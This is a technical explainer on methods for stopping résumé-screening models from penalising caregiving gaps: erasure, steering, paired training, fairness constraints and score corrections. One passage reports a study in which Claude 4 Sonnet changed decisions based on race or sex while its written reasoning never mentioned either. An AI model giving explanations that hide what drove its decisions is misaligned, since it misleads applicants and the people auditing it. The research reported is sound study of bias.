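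They recovered most of this loss with TC-LEACE, a version of LEACE that removes differences only between people with the same outcome, such as patients who all have a collapsed lung. The linear model's performance rose to 0.865, and the tube was about as hard to detect within each group of patients as after ordinary LEACE.

In hiring, this would mean removing differences between caregivers and others who are equally qualified, which is close to what many employers want. But it requires an unbiased record of who is qualified. Skills test results would be safer than past callbacks, because a method that relied on callbacks would treat the recruiters' penalty as a real difference in qualifications and preserve it.

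### What erasure leaves behind

A nonlinear predictor can sometimes detect a caregiving gap from a representation even when no linear predictor can. Suppose people with gaps write either very short or very long personal statements, and everyone else writes medium ones. The average length could be the same in both groups, so a linear predictor couldn't use length to tell them apart. A predictor that checks for extreme lengths could do so easily. Language models can make that kind of distinction because they process their representations in many nonlinear steps.

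He and colleagues measured how much this matters using photographs of faces, with traits such as smiling. After LEACE, linear predictors scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on new images, while small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. Chance is again 0.5. Résumés may not show the same pattern, but the difference between the two kinds of predictor is large enough to take seriously.

The same experiments show how an audit of erasure can go wrong. On the data used to calculate the edit, LEACE guarantees that a linear predictor scores exactly 0.5, yet an employer could present that score as proof of success. An auditor should test on new résumés and include nonlinear predictors. The auditor should also check whether the gap is detectable among equally qualified people, since He and colleagues found that such a leak could be missed in the overall results.

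Stronger erasure may not be practical. *LEACE* conjectures that it is infeasible to block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data came about. Nobody knows that about how people write résumés. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) presents one method for nonlinear erasure, but cautions that erasure does not guarantee fairness and that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection.

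However, a hiring model does not necessarily use everything that a strong predictor could detect. The practical test is whether erasure changes the model's decisions.

### Editing language models that screen résumés

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran such a test for race and sex. They gave language models real IT résumés with different names and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

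The models' explanations did not disclose this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An employer also could not rely on a model's explanation for rejecting a payroll applicant to reveal a caregiving penalty.

The researchers then edited the internal representations of four open models. They worked in these steps:

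1. They ran the model on invented examples that differed in race or sex and averaged its internal numbers for each group.
2. They used the difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, as the direction that represents the trait.
3. While the model read a real résumé, they moved its internal numbers to the midpoint between the groups along that direction, at every layer and every word.

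This reduced the bias to below one percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 in all. The models also remained useful. Average acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, three models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points, and the smallest, Gemma-3 12B, lost 3.7.

In the most relevant test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added a line about a college alumni network. Some résumés mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others mentioned Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit to the models greatly reduced this bias, even though the researchers had calculated it from names, without using any colleges. The line may have signalled prestige as well as race. Still, an edit for race reduced the bias, which suggests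 that the models had been inferring race from the colleges and that an edit can reduce the effect of a stand-in nobody listed in advance.

Part of the reason may be that the researchers did not retrain the models afterwards. In the biographies experiment, refitting the classifier after the erasure brought back most of the bias. If an employer edits a model and does not retrain it, the model cannot learn new stand-ins, although it may keep using any that it already relies on independently of the trait.

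Other edits have worked less well. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but transferred poorly to differently worded prompts. In their own early experiments, setting the trait's direction to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. All of these methods require access to the model's internal numbers, which employers do not have when they use a closed model over the internet.

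Karvonen and Marks did not test caregiving gaps, and adapting their method would require at least two changes. One is to move applicants to the no-gap average instead of the midpoint. The midpoint makes sense for sex, where neither group is the standard, but an employer who wants to ignore a gap wants everyone judged as if they had none. If scores change in proportion to the edit, moving to the midpoint would raise the payroll applicant's score from 61 to 65.5 and lower the score of the same applicant without a break from 70 to 65.5. Moving both to the no-gap average would give them 70.

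The employer would also have to choose which résumés to compare when calculating the direction. Comparing caregivers with employed applicants would capture everything that separates the two groups, including how recently they used their skills. Comparing caregivers with people who were out of work for just as long after a layoff would capture only what is specific to caregiving, so the model could still consider time away from work.

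## Training on paired résumés

An employer can train a hiring model to ignore a caregiving gap instead of hiding the gap. The counterfactual pairs that auditors use to test a model can also be used to train it. Software takes the payroll applicant's résumé and writes a copy in which she never took the break. For an applicant who never took one, it writes a copy with a break added. Each copy needs a label, such as "invited" or "rejected".

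There are two ways to use the pairs. Counterfactual augmentation adds the copies to the training data and trains the model as usual. A consistency loss adds a term that punishes the model for scoring the two versions of a résumé differently:

training loss = error in predicting the labels + λ × average difference in score within a pair

A larger λ puts more weight on equal scores. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) compared both methods on software that detects toxic comments. Both methods aim at invariance, but whether they also keep the model from rebuilding a penalty depends on the labels.

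### Which label the copy gets

The obvious rule is to give each copy the same label as its original, as Garg and colleagues did for augmentation. In the running example, recruiters called back 4.9% of applicants with a gap and 15.3% of those without one, whether or not the résumé had the irrelevant signal.

Of the 200 people who have the signal, 136 have a gap and 64 do not. After copying, the set of versions with a gap contains 136 originals and 64 copies, and the set without a gap contains the reverse. Both sets have the same 200 labels, so both have a callback rate of 8.2%. Likewise, people without the signal have a rate of 14.5% in both sets. The model therefore gives the gap no weight, but the signal still lowers the predicted callback rate by 6.24 percentage points, the same as after deletion. Recruiters' rejections because of the gap are still in the data, and the signal is now the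 best available predictor of them.

Applying a consistency loss to the original records gives the same result. In a linear model, each point it removes from the penalty for a gap adds 0.6 points to the penalty for the signal, because 68% of people with the signal have a gap, compared with 8% of people without the signal. Once λ is large enough to bring the gap's weight close to zero, the penalty for the signal is nearly the full 6.24 points.

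The employer could instead build pairs only from the 800 applicants without a gap, leaving out the caregivers' own records. Every copy would then show a gap but have the label of someone whom recruiters never penalised for one. The callback rate would be 15.3% with or without the gap and with or without the signal, so giving weight to either would not improve the model's predictions.

| Training data | Cost of the gap | Cost of the signal | Caregivers' average shortfall |
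|---|---|---|---|
| Past records, no pairs | 10.4 | 0 | 10.4 |
| Pairs from everyone, copies keep their originals' labels | 0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Pairs only from applicants without a gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out the caregivers' records is essential. If they stay in with their old, penalised labels, they make up 136 of the résumés that show both a gap and the signal. A model flexible enough to treat that combination separately would then score real caregivers an average of 5.1 points below everyone else, about half the original penalty.

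For a simple model with a column for the gap, the employer could drop the column, train on the 800 records, and get the same result without writing any copies. But a language model will encounter lines about childcare in real applications, and it already has associations with them from its earlier training, so it needs examples in which such lines make no difference.

The method assumes that proxies did not affect the labels of applicants without a gap. Suppose recruiters took the signal as a hint of motherhood and called back only 11.3% of the 64 people who had it but no gap. The model would learn a four-point penalty for the signal, and caregivers would score 2.4 points lower than others on average. This could well happen, since Weisshaar's results suggest that some employers penalise mothers even without a gap. The employer could check by comparing callback rates with and without the signal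 among the 800, but with only 64 people in one group, the margin of error would be about nine points.

Labels from skills tests would avoid this problem if the tests are fair, but few employers have test results for every past applicant. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) trains on gender-biased scores because unbiased labels are rarely available in real recruitment.

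An employer who uses a general-purpose language model may have no past decisions to train on. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a way around this, in which the model's own answer to a clean prompt becomes the target for the same prompt with an irrelevant cue added. For the payroll applicant, the model would score her résumé without the break, get 70, and be trained to give 70 to the version with the break. Training toward the clean score matters because a loss that penalized only the difference would be just as low if both versions scored 61. The assumption about proxies also applies here, because if the model deducts points for volunteering at a school, the target of 70 already includes that deduction.

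### Writing the copies

Removing the payroll applicant's break leaves two years to account for. The edited résumé could list eight years of experience instead of six, or keep the six years and move her graduation two years later. The right choice depends on whether experience should count.

Her model awards two points for each year of experience. If it is trained to give equal scores to six years with a break and eight years without one, it has to add four points for the break, stop rewarding experience, or do some of each. Training with the six-year copy teaches the model to ignore only the break itself, so differences in experience still count. An employer who can show that experience improves performance should use that copy, while one who cannot has a good case for using the eight-year copy.

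The copy of a résumé has to change the dates as well as remove the gap, because a model can infer the gap from the dates. The model in the previous section did so by adding 6.5 points for each year of experience and subtracting 4.5 for each year since graduation. If the copy omits the line about childcare but keeps the dates, it still scores 61, the same as the original, so training has no difference to correct. If the copy also moves her graduation to six years ago, it scores 58 + 6.5 × 6 − 4.5 × 6 = 70. The loss then includes the nine-point difference, which training can remove.

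The model can also learn to ignore looser signals, such as a "room mom" role or a phrase typical of mothers' résumés, if the copies vary those too. But somebody first has to list the signals and decide which are irrelevant to the job. Keeping the accounts of a parents' association may hint at motherhood, but it is also relevant experience for a payroll job. Choosing training labels that don't penalise caregiving is more valuable because it can handle signals that nobody has listed.

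Language models can write the paired résumés. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model for two versions of a résumé, one with a given concept and one without, that are otherwise as similar as possible. When the concept concerns experience, the prompt tells the model to adjust years and roles to match. Simple word swaps are riskier. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, warns that they cannot guarantee fluent text and that counterfactual copies may introduce new spurious correlations. Some copies also make little sense. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) gives examples of sentences that become less likely when another group's name replaces the original. Similarly, a résumé would look odd if it showed an unbroken career and a place on a returners' programme.

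Writing style is probably the easiest false correlation to create. If a language model writes all the versions with a gap and people wrote all the versions without one, the hiring model can tell them apart by style. That could affect scores, since *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference independent of candidate quality. Passing both versions through the same rewriting model should prevent most of this.

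The wording of the explanation for the gap should also vary, or the model may learn to ignore one particular sentence. In their audit, Chen and Xiao used two independently written passages for each combination of background and cue strength, and kept all the preceding text identical. Training pairs could follow the same plan, with explanations that range from "full-time parent" to "family reasons".

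An employer who cannot write convincing paired résumés can instead train the model with a penalty on average differences between caregivers and others. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) shows that the right penalty depends on whether the text causes the label or the reverse. The résumé influences whether an applicant gets a callback, but the applicant's skill influences what the résumé says, so a penalty designed for one label may be wrong for the other.

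### Results from classifiers

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a hiring model on pairs of résumés differing in a caregiving gap. The evidence comes from other traits and mostly from other tasks.

Garg and colleagues trained their classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. The untreated model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. They used 35 identity terms for training and kept others back, then measured how much a prediction changed when one term replaced another in a harmless comment:

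| Method | Terms used in training | Terms kept back |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Consistency loss, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The consistency loss almost eliminated the difference on the trained terms, while augmentation barely reduced it. In the running example, augmentation brings the weight on the caregiving gap to zero because the model fits the averages perfectly. A neural network trained on text evidently does not always fit them perfectly, so the consistency loss is the better choice for an employer who wants invariance.

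Neither method changed the classifier's overall ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones. But the consistency model missed 83 toxic comments that the untreated model had caught, and caught only 20 that the untreated model had missed. In 27 of the 83, the two versions of the comment should have received different scores, because the comment was an insult only when it named a particular group. Some résumé pairs could have the same problem. If a job requires a licence that lapsed during the break, the two résumés describe applicants who are not equally qualified, and the employer should leave that pair out.

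The closest experiment in hiring concerns age. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, trained classifiers on a correspondence study that had sent about 40,000 fictitious résumés to American employers. Younger applicants got callbacks 19% of the time, and middle-aged and older ones 14%. The researchers did not add copies to the data. They used imagined copies, or "virtual twins", to correct the labels:

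1. They trained a model on the employers' decisions and used it to predict each applicant's chance of a callback both as a younger and as an older person.
2. They found the younger applicants with a callback, and the older ones without, whose predictions depended most on age.
3. They reversed those applicants' labels, one from each group at a time, until the callback rates were equal.

They compared this with a common shortcut, deleting rejected older applicants at random until the rates match. For each age group, they measured how often the classifier gave callbacks to applicants labelled for rejection, then took the difference. The shortcut seemed to overcorrect when measured with the employers' own labels, favouring older applicants by 3.1 points, but with the corrected labels it still favoured younger ones by 4.2 points. Training on corrected labels reduced that gap to 1.7 points, and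 the classifier's ability to predict callbacks fell by about one percentage point.

These results support the point about labels, with two reservations. The researchers corrected the test labels by the same method as the training labels, which favours their method in the comparison. The classifiers were also poor at predicting callbacks, ranking a successful applicant above an unsuccessful one less than 60% of the time. The small loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how much a better model would lose.

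Sariola and colleagues also tested something close to a proxy, the ability to speak Spanish. Speaking Spanish raised an applicant's chance of a callback, and it was unrelated to age in the original data because the researchers had assigned it at random. Sariola and colleagues then resampled the data so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish. Even with corrected labels, the classifiers favoured younger applicants. Spanish may be a genuine qualification for some of these jobs, so some of that difference may be fair, but correcting the labels for age did not remove the effect of a strong correlate of age.

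An employer could instead train a model on a correspondence study of caregiving gaps. Researchers in such a study assign gaps at random, so gaps are unrelated to everything else on the résumé, and the model can't use other details to reproduce the penalty for them. But Weisshaar's 3,374 applications would be a small training set, and invented résumés lack much of the variety of real ones.

### Results from language models

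The further training that language models receive after learning from text can strengthen their response to personal traits. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) compared models before and after instruction training on 70,800 hiring decisions each. The weight in favour of women rose from 0.025 to 0.136, and the weight against disabled applicants rose from 0.035 to 0.072. But the weight on work experience rose even more, from 0.064 to 0.403, so the disability penalty shrank relative to the weight on experience. The trained models seem to respond more strongly to almost everything on a résumé. The larger reward for experience could itself disadvantage caregivers, who have fewer years of it.

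Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tried to prevent such changes by training on paired prompts. They started with a small model whose instruction training had included no references to people. It treated groups alike but was not very helpful. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a second model, the reward model, rates highly. The prompts in each pair differed only in the race or sex of the person mentioned, and that difference should not have affected the answer. Ordinary training made the model more helpful but also widened the differences between groups, partly because the reward model rated identical answers higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

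The researchers tested four ways of linking the two halves of a pair. All four kept most of the gain in helpfulness and slowed the growth of the differences, but none stopped it. The best one took the answer written for one group, swapped words such as "he" and "she", and compared the two answers' ratings under the same prompt, so that the reward model's tendency to give higher ratings under one prompt cancelled out.

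Another of the four methods pushed the model towards the same next word for both prompts. It did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests but much worse on written answers, where the model inserted remarks about the person's group. A hiring model trained this way might shortlist caregivers at the same rate as other applicants but still write less favourable summaries of them for the recruiter.

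Instructions sometimes reduce bias more than training does. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of instructing models with four ways of training them, using questions that invite a stereotype. One training method, preference training, shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same question. It raised the share of unbiased answers from 52% to 59% for Llama 3.1 and lowered it slightly for Qwen 2.5, while scores on general tests moved by two points at most. Telling the models to reason step by step and avoid bias raised the share to 83% for Llama and 87% for Qwen. However, these questions let the model answer that it cannot tell, while a résumé screener has to give a score.

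### Whether the indifference carries over

An employer cannot write pairs for every occupation, every kind of care and every way of describing a break, and the classifier results suggest that the training may not carry over well to cases the pairs leave out. Garg and colleagues found that the consistency loss reduced the difference by 99% on terms used in training but by only 16% on other terms.

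Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a similar pattern across different kinds of edit. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs in which a small edit reversed the correct answer. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on new replacements from 75% to 80% but lowered it on insertions from 75% to 69%. They also proved that a linear model trained on pairs that edit only some of the relevant features can perform worse than one trained without pairs.

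That result suggests a risk in adding pairs in which a missing qualification turns an invitation into a rejection. An employer might add them out of worry that pairs with equal labels will teach the model to ignore real qualifications. Wang and Culotta (2020) used reversed labels of this kind in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* and improved accuracy by 12% to 25% on texts that people had rewritten. But if every rejected résumé in these pairs lacks the same payroll certificate, the model may learn to rely on the certificate and neglect other qualifications.

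Larger language models seem to generalise better. Xu and colleagues found that preference training on gender alone reduced other biases nearly as well as training on all of them. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) also reports that a language model trained on gender showed less bias on every other dimension tested. Outside hiring, however, Kutasov and colleagues found in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that training Claude directly on cases like those in a test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits.

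A model that generalizes from gender bias to age bias may still not generalize from a caregiving gap to the signals that accompany it. It could learn a general rule against stereotypes and still mark down a phrase it has never connected with caregiving. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) masked explicit gender in model-written training data for a hiring task in which men were at a disadvantage. The share of men selected rose, but a difference between men and women remained.

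Training can create a new problem while solving the old one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised a language model for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases, and none came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it. The comparison is loose because their model was writing answers rather than scoring résumés, but the running example shows the same kind of shift, from the gap to the signal.

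An employer can test how far the model's indifference to caregiving gaps extends by keeping some material out of training. For example, it could train the model on childcare breaks in payroll and sales applications, then test it on breaks to care for a parent, explanations by a different writer, and applications for nursing jobs. The Flemish recruiters made little distinction between kinds of care, but a model trained only on childcare may treat them differently. If its penalty for a childcare break falls to zero but a break to look after a father with dementia still lowers the score by nine points, the employer needs to add pairs about other kinds of care.

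## Constraining or correcting the model's scores

An employer can also leave the résumés unchanged and require the model's scores to meet a condition, such as equal averages for applicants with and without a caregiving gap. Researchers call this a fairness constraint. The employer can impose it during training or adjust the scores afterwards. A related method estimates how much past decisions penalized caregiving gaps and leaves that penalty out of new scores.

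### Limiting the difference during training

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, train a model to be as accurate as possible while limiting the covariance between its scores and a trait. Let Gᵢ be 1 if applicant i has a gap and 0 if not, let Ḡ be the share of applicants with a gap, and let dᵢ be the applicant's distance from the model's line between acceptance and rejection. The limit is:

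−c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (Gᵢ − Ḡ) × dᵢ ≤ c

For a yes-or-no trait, this covariance equals the difference between the two groups' average distances, multiplied by both groups' shares of the applicants. In the running example, 200 of 1,000 applicants have a gap, so the multiplier is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Setting c to 0.16 lets the averages differ by up to one unit, and setting it to zero makes them equal.

A limit of zero would end the rebuilt penalty in that example. The signal is much more common on caregivers' résumés, so any deduction for it lowers their average score more than other applicants'. If the model scores only the signal, it must give the signal no weight to equalise the averages. But if caregivers also have two years less experience, the model can equalise them by giving the signal the same credit as 3⅓ years of experience, the same distortion that concept erasure produced.

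Equal average scores also do not guarantee equal pass rates. Suppose half the caregivers score 5, the other half score 15, and everyone else scores 10. With a cut-off of 8, everyone else passes but only half the caregivers do. Zafar and colleagues limit the covariance because pass rates are much harder to constrain directly during training.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found a way to constrain the pass rates themselves:

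minimise the error rate, subject to |group's pass rate − overall pass rate| ≤ ε for each group

One method trains an ordinary model many times, with different penalties for its decisions. If caregivers pass too rarely, the next round lowers the penalty for accepting a caregiver and raises it for accepting anyone else. These changes must add up to zero across all applicants, so if 20% are caregivers, lowering the penalty by 0.4 for each caregiver means raising it by 0.1 for each other applicant. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random for each decision.

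Random choice is awkward in hiring because the same résumé could pass one day and fail the next. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a range of penalties and keeps a single model. That model may be less accurate or slightly exceed the limit. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such methods, notes that the difference between two groups can be up to twice the limit the employer sets. This is because the limit applies to the gap between each group's rate and the overall rate. With 20% caregivers, a limit of two points would allow a difference of 2.5 points.

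Both methods need to know who had a gap during training, but not when the model scores a new applicant.

### Setting separate cut-offs afterwards

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the model as it is and choose a different cut-off for each group. Cut-offs can equalise pass rates, but Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could do that by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. They propose a condition called equal opportunity:

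P(pass | qualified, gap) = P(pass | qualified, no gap)

A stricter condition, equalized odds, requires the same for unqualified people.

Suppose 100 of the 200 caregivers and 480 of the 800 other applicants can pass a payroll test. A cut-off of 65 lets through 60 of those 100 caregivers (60%) and 384 of those 480 other applicants (80%). To meet equal opportunity, the employer could lower the caregivers' cut-off until 80 of the 100 get through. If the model deducts nine points from every caregiver and the qualified people in both groups are otherwise alike, that cut-off is 56. The payroll applicant, who scored 61, would then get through.

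To use separate cut-offs, the employer must know whether each applicant has a caregiving gap when the model scores them. This is easier to know than an applicant's sex, because many applicants state their gaps. Guessing for the rest is risky. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) warns that estimates of equalized odds can be inconsistent if they rely on a trait inferred from the other features.

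The record of who was qualified is a bigger problem. If the employer uses past callbacks as that record, about ten caregivers and 122 other applicants in the running example count as qualified. A model that copied every past decision would accept all of them and reject everyone else, so it would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds while keeping the whole 10.4-point penalty. Ten caregivers are also too few for setting a cut-off, since the margin of error on their pass rate could be about 30 percentage points.

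| Method | What it equalises | When it needs to know who has a gap | Does the fairness condition need a record of who was qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance limit | Average distance from the dividing line | Training | No |
| Reductions, equal pass rates | Pass rates | Training | No |
| Reductions, equalized odds | Pass rates among the qualified, and among the unqualified | Training | Yes |
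| Separate cut-offs, equal pass rates | Pass rates | Setting the cut-offs and scoring | No |
| Separate cut-offs, equal opportunity | Pass rates among the qualified | Setting the cut-offs and scoring | Yes |

### Choosing which groups to equalise

Sex is a protected trait, so an employer might compare women with men instead of caregivers with everyone else. Let 180 of 500 women and 20 of 500 men in the running example have a gap. If the model predicts past callbacks accurately, women average 11.6% and men 14.9%. Adding 3.3 points to every woman's score makes the averages equal, but it does little for caregivers:

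| Applicants | Original score | 3.3 points added for women | 10.4 points added for caregivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 women with a gap | 4.9% | 8.2% | 15.3% |
| 320 women without a gap | 15.3% | 18.6% | 15.3% |
| 20 men with a gap | 4.9% | 4.9% | 15.3% |
| 480 men without a gap | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.3% |

Women with a caregiving gap still score 10.4 points below other women. Most of the added points go to the 320 women who had no penalty, and the 20 fathers get none. Equalising the scores of caregivers and non-caregivers also equalises those of men and women here, because the caregiving gap was the only reason their scores differed. If recruiters had penalised women for other reasons too, the employer would need to constrain both comparisons.

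### How a constrained model can reward the wrong people

An employer that doesn't want to openly add points to women's scores could instead hide sex from the model and constrain it to give women and men the same average score. If a caregiving gap were the only feature that differed between the sexes, the model could satisfy this constraint only by ignoring the gap. But other features of real résumés also differ between the sexes, so the model can satisfy the constraint without ignoring the gap.

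Suppose a phrase that is irrelevant to the job appears on half of women's résumés and a tenth of men's, whether or not the applicant has a gap. The linear model that best fits past callbacks while giving women and men the same average score would deduct 5.7 points for a gap and add 4.6 for the phrase. The employer could truthfully report equal averages, even though a man with the phrase and no gap would score 17.6% and a mother with a gap and without the phrase would score 7.2%.

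*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) demonstrates this problem with invented hiring data on 2,000 people. Past employers in the data had hired on work experience alone, which averaged about five years for women and 11 for men. Women also tended to have longer hair. The researchers applied the method of Zafar and colleagues, using sex in training but hiding it when the model made decisions. The model hired men and women at nearly equal rates because it rewarded long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected.

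The same thing happened with more ordinary features than hair length. Lipton and colleagues took about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science and relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected, to simulate past bias. The model used features such as country of origin, interests and test scores, which together predicted sex only slightly better than chance. Even so, the constraint changed the decisions for 43 students in the test data from admission to rejection, and five of them were women whose other features looked typical of men.

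*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a model could favour applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. This would leave women in male-dominated subfields worse off. In hiring, a constraint on sex could similarly favour applicants from jobs that employ many women over a mother returning to engineering.

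The method of Agarwal and colleagues can produce the same distortion. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, simulated data in which one feature had no effect on the outcome. The constrained model relied more on that feature as the feature's correlation with the protected trait grew. The model used it to offset the difference between groups, which let it make more use of another feature that did predict the outcome.

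Separate cut-offs for women and men avoid this because the candidates the model scores highest in each group still pass first. Lipton and colleagues proved that, if the model's probabilities are correct, no other way of reaching the same pass rates is more accurate. Whether the law allows an employer to use sex this way is a separate question.

Cut-offs also preserve any mistakes in the ranking. The earlier model that used the signal and added points for a gap gave the groups equal average scores, but it scored caregivers with the signal at 12.0% and equally qualified caregivers without it at 18.2%.

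### Estimating the penalty and leaving it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to stop useful features from acting as proxies without removing them. Applied to a caregiving gap, it first trains the model with the gap included:

past callback = β₀ + β₁ × signal + β₂ × experience + β₃ × gap + error

It then keeps these weights but gives every applicant the same value for the gap, usually the average:

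score = β₀ + β₁ × signal + β₂ × experience + β₃ × Ḡ

It may seem odd to train a model on the feature it is supposed to ignore. But when the gap is missing from training, the signal takes over part of its weight:

signal's weight without the gap = β₁ + β₃ × α

Here α is how much more common gaps are among people with the signal. In the running example, α is 0.60 and β₁ is zero, which gives the 6.24-point penalty for the signal that appeared after the gap was deleted. When the gap is included, the whole 10.4-point penalty falls on the gap and the signal's weight stays at zero. Giving everyone the average gap value of 0.2 then produces a score of 13.2% for every applicant, so neither the original penalty nor any rebuilt penalty remains.

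*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), a law review article on risk scores in criminal courts, illustrates the method with 100 hypothetical defendants. When the model leaves out race, a criminal record raises a defendant's predicted chance of missing a court date by 70.7 percentage points. When the model includes race, the increase is 54.1 points, so 16.6 points of the original increase came from the record acting as a proxy for race.

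The correction keeps score differences that come from legitimate qualifications. In the earlier payroll example, leaving the gap out of training inflated the value of a year's experience from two points to three, and including it brings the value back to two. An employer who doubts that experience predicts performance has to address that question separately.

The employer also has to include the trait that recruiters responded to. In the running example, recruiters penalised the gap, so training with sex and then giving everyone the same value for sex would not remove the caregiving penalty. In the first section's pool of 1,000 applicants, recruiters penalised women and ignored gaps, so including sex would be the right correction. If the employer doesn't know which trait recruiters responded to, it can include both.

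For models that are not linear, Grabowicz and colleagues average each applicant's predictions over the possible values of the trait:

score = 0.2 × prediction with a gap + 0.8 × prediction without one

In a linear model, this is the same as Pope and Sydnor's correction. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) proves that such a mixture best predicts what fair decisions would have been, as long as the discrimination added or subtracted a fixed amount for each group.

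### When the correction fails

That proviso matters because recruiters may not penalise every caregiver equally. Keeping the average penalty at 10.4 points, suppose a gap costs 12 points for people with the signal and seven for people without it. A linear model can't represent this difference, so it gives the signal some weight for everyone. The table shows how far below other applicants caregivers would still score after the correction in this case and two others:

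| What recruiters did or the data recorded | Caregivers' remaining shortfall |
|---|---|
| Same penalty for every gap, all gaps recorded | 0 |
| Larger penalty for gaps that come with the signal | 1.3 points |
| Same penalty for every gap, but half the gaps unrecorded | 2.5 points |
| An extra four-point penalty for the signal itself | 2.4 points |

A more flexible model can learn that the penalty for a gap varies, but the shortfall then depends on which gap value the employer assigns to everyone. Averaging over the gap leaves a shortfall of 0.6 points, because everyone receives a fifth of the penalty and the penalty is larger for people with the signal. Scoring everyone as if they had no gap removes the shortfall, so it is the safer choice here, although averaging works equally well when the penalty is the same for everyone.

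Unrecorded gaps are probably the most common problem. Recruiters may notice two missing years that the employer's database does not list as a caregiving gap. Rejections of people with the signal then have no recorded explanation, so the model attributes them to the signal. If nobody recorded any gaps, the shortfall would be 3.7 points, as it was after deletion. Recording half of the gaps removes only a third of the shortfall.

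Like training on pairs, the correction cannot detect bias against the signal. The employer would have to remove the signal or correct for it as it does for the gap.

Finally, the data must include some applicants whose other features do not reveal whether they have a gap. In the earlier example, years since graduation minus experience equaled the gap exactly, so nobody could tell from the data which of the three features recruiters were responding to. Near-perfect prediction is almost as bad, because if the other features predict the gap with an R² of 0.99, the margin of error on the gap's weight is ten times what it would be if they were unrelated to it. Including people who spent time out of work for reasons other than caregiving would help.

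### What fairer scores cost in accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues tested several methods on data about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, holding back a quarter of each dataset to test the models on new people. Almost all the methods greatly reduced the difference between groups with little loss of accuracy. The loss was largest on Dutch census data, where the models predicted who had a prestigious occupation. Using separate cut-offs for each group left differences that were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes made more errors than the new method.

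Lipton and colleagues compared the method of Zafar and colleagues with separate cut-offs on five other datasets. Each ratio below is the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's, so 100% means equal rates. The last column shows the ratio that separate cut-offs reached at the same accuracy as the constrained model.

| Prediction | Accuracy, ordinary / constrained | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, constrained | Ratio, separate cut-offs |
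|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 85% / 85% | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to marketing | 89% / 89% | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 82% / 74% | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaving | 87% / 86% | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaving | 80% / 79% | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The constrained model made the ratio slightly worse on two datasets, and on one of them it also lost eight percentage points of accuracy. Training with a constraint does not guarantee a fairer model, so the employer still has to measure the result.

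Grabowicz and colleagues found a different trade-off on three public datasets. Their averaging method left larger differences between groups than most of the constrained models did, but it was significantly more accurate than some of them. Averaging removes the effect of the trait and keeps the effects of other features, so the groups' scores can still differ if their qualifications do. An employer who judged the method only by the groups' average scores might wrongly conclude that it had failed.

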